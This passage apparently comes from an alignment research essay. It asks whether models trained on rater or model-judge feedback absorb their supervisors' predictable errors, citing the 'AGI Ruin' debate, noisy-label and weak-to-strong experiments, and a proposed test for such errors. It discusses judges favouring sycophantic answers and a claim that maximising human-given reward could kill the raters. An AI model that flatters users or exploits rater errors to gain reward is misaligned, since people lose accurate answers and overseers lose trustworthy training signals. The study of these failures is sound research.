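Panels of model judges have the same problem. If three judges each choose the sycophantic answer 80% of the time, independently on any given pair, a majority of them chooses it about 90% of the time. Pooling raters can reduce a bias only if their biases differ, for example if some prefer long answers and others prefer short ones.

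Comparing judges doesn't reveal a bias they share either. When the evaluator in *Wrong but Useful* re-judged a sample of messages it had put in one category, it gave 76% of them the same label again. Evaluators from two other model families agreed with the original label on 66%, with an interval of 52–78%. Re-judging can expose a judge's inconsistency, and comparing it with other judges can expose biases they don't share.

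### Do models learn raters' predictable errors?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Predicting their ratings as well as possible means predicting these errors, so a model that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors too. He also claims that perfectly maximising the rewards people give would kill those people. Label-noise theory bears on what the model learns, but it doesn't settle what happens when a powerful system maximises the learned reward.

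In reply, critics point to experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, in which networks learned to recognise digits from mostly wrong labels, and networks still learned well when the errors favoured easily confused classes. They also cite Burns and colleagues, who found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes. The critics argue that these students should have done much worse if models readily adopted any error that is simple to describe.

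Yudkowsky's defenders answer that in the noisy-label experiments, the correct label was at least as common as any wrong one. They read the results as showing that accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50% when the most common wrong label became as frequent as the correct one. They think Yudkowsky's claim is about cases where raters usually choose the wrong label.

Part of the dispute is about what it means to learn an error. Suppose someone relabels 20% of handwritten 1s as 7s, an error with a compact description. Given enough data, a student trained with log loss will assign "7" a probability of 0.2 when shown a 1, so it has learned the error, as the defenders say. But its most probable answer is still "1", so its accuracy doesn't suffer, as the critics say. If it sampled its answers from its probabilities, it would be wrong on 20% of 1s. If 60% of the 1s had been relabelled, its most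 probable answer for a 1 would always be "7".

How easy an error is to describe affects how soon a student learns it. The error changes the student's best guess only for inputs where the wrong label is the most common one. The critics' experiments show that an easily described error can be harmless, but they mostly leave out the case the defenders worry about.

With two classes, a wrong majority verdict doesn't necessarily damage the ranking. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw a supporting argument accepted 75% of correct answers and 58% of wrong ones, so they judged most answers in both classes "correct". If those rates were the same for every answer in each class, only the threshold would have to change. The ranking is at risk when the majority accepts some wrong answers and rejects others, as with the misconception that the supervisor shared.

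The evidence from weak supervisors is harder to interpret, because some questions are hard for both models, and a student can repeat a wrong label without having learned it from the supervisor. One defender roughly estimates from Burns and colleagues' charts that the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and that the student agrees with 90% of its right labels and 70% of its wrong ones. The student is then wrong on 6% + 28% = 34% of cases, and the defender attributes the 28 points to copying. Copying would account for only 12 of those points if the student would have agreed with 40% of the wrong labels even after training on true ones.

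The 2025 blog post also gives a reason why even a considerably stronger student might not copy its supervisor. Imitating a weaker system exactly can take much more capacity than the system itself has, just as emulating old video games faithfully takes a far more powerful computer. But the post's author still expects a strong enough student to learn its supervisor's errors eventually, and suggests limiting the total influence of the weak labels, however many there are.

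To settle the question for human raters, researchers would need many independent judgments of each answer, along with the true label. They could then count the answers that most raters get wrong and check whether those answers share a feature that a student could learn.

### Predicting the supervisor's errors

A small set of true labels makes it possible to test the independence condition for a particular supervisor and student:

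1. Take a random sample of cases that the supervisor has labelled but the student hasn't trained on, and find the true label of each.
2. Separate the true positives from the true negatives.
3. Within each class, train a simple classifier on the student's internal features to predict which of the supervisor's labels are wrong.
4. Measure the AUC of these predictions on cases that the classifier hasn't seen.
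5. Shuffle the record of which labels were wrong within each class and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, to see what AUC chance alone would give.

If the real AUC is clearly higher than the shuffled ones in either class, the errors depend on information available to the student, so they aren't class-conditional.

Suppose the sample contains 200 correct answers, of which the supervisor rejected 60. By chance, the AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.045. If the supervisor rejects 5% of short correct answers and 55% of long ones, with equal numbers of each, length alone predicts its errors with an AUC of 0.80, far above chance. But style has only a small effect in the earlier example, where the supervisor rejected 26% of polished sound arguments and 35% of plain ones, and it gives an AUC of only 0.55. The sample would need about 640 sound arguments to put that AUC two standard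 errors above chance, and more if the classifier first had to learn that style matters.

Failing to predict the errors therefore doesn't prove that the condition holds. The sample may be too small, the classifier may be too simple, or the student may develop the relevant feature only during training. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because true labels are easiest to get for cases that people can judge reliably. The supervisor may make different mistakes on the rest.

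A classifier can predict the supervisor's errors even when they leave the ranking intact, as can happen with errors on close calls. The next step would be to estimate the flip rates for the groups of cases where the classifier predicts the most errors. Rates above one half are a clear warning, as are differences between two groups' rates that are large enough to reverse their order in the ranking.

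*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses small curated sets of concise and less sycophantic responses to find biased preference labels in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human choices between dialogue responses. It does this with influence functions, which estimate how training on one example affects a model's performance on others. To check the method, four annotators, including two of the researchers, compared the responses again for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones, without seeing the original choices. Researchers using this method must already know which bias to look for. The within-class check doesn't require them to know what misleads the supervisor, but it does need true labels.

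| Supervision | What causes errors within a class | Can the student see the cause? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters comparing answers | Length, style, agreement with the user, close calls | Yes, mostly | Fails, though errors on close calls alone can preserve the ranking |
| Human raters swayed by a source label | What they believe about the author | Only if the text gives it away | Close for this cause, if the label is unrelated to the text within each class |
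| Model judge with a rubric | Features of the text that the judge overvalues | Yes | Fails |
| Automatic answer checker | Answer format, wrong reference answers | Format yes, reference errors sometimes | Fails for varied formats, but errors can be very rare for letters and integers |
| Unit tests | Faults that the tests don't cover | Yes, in the code | Fails |
| Pooled raters | Biases that the raters share | Usually | Fails, often more sharply than for a single rater |
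| Random clerical slips | Wrong button, misplaced entry | No | Meets the condition if slips are equally likely for all cases in a class |
| Small model on shared input | Features of the text that mislead the model | Yes, in principle | Fails, though a student may not learn every error |
| Supervisor with separate evidence | Misleading evidence | Only through traces in its own input | Meets the condition if evidence and input are independent given the class |
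| Labels from later outcomes | Events after the decision | Only if the input predicts them | Close if those events are unrelated to the input within each class |
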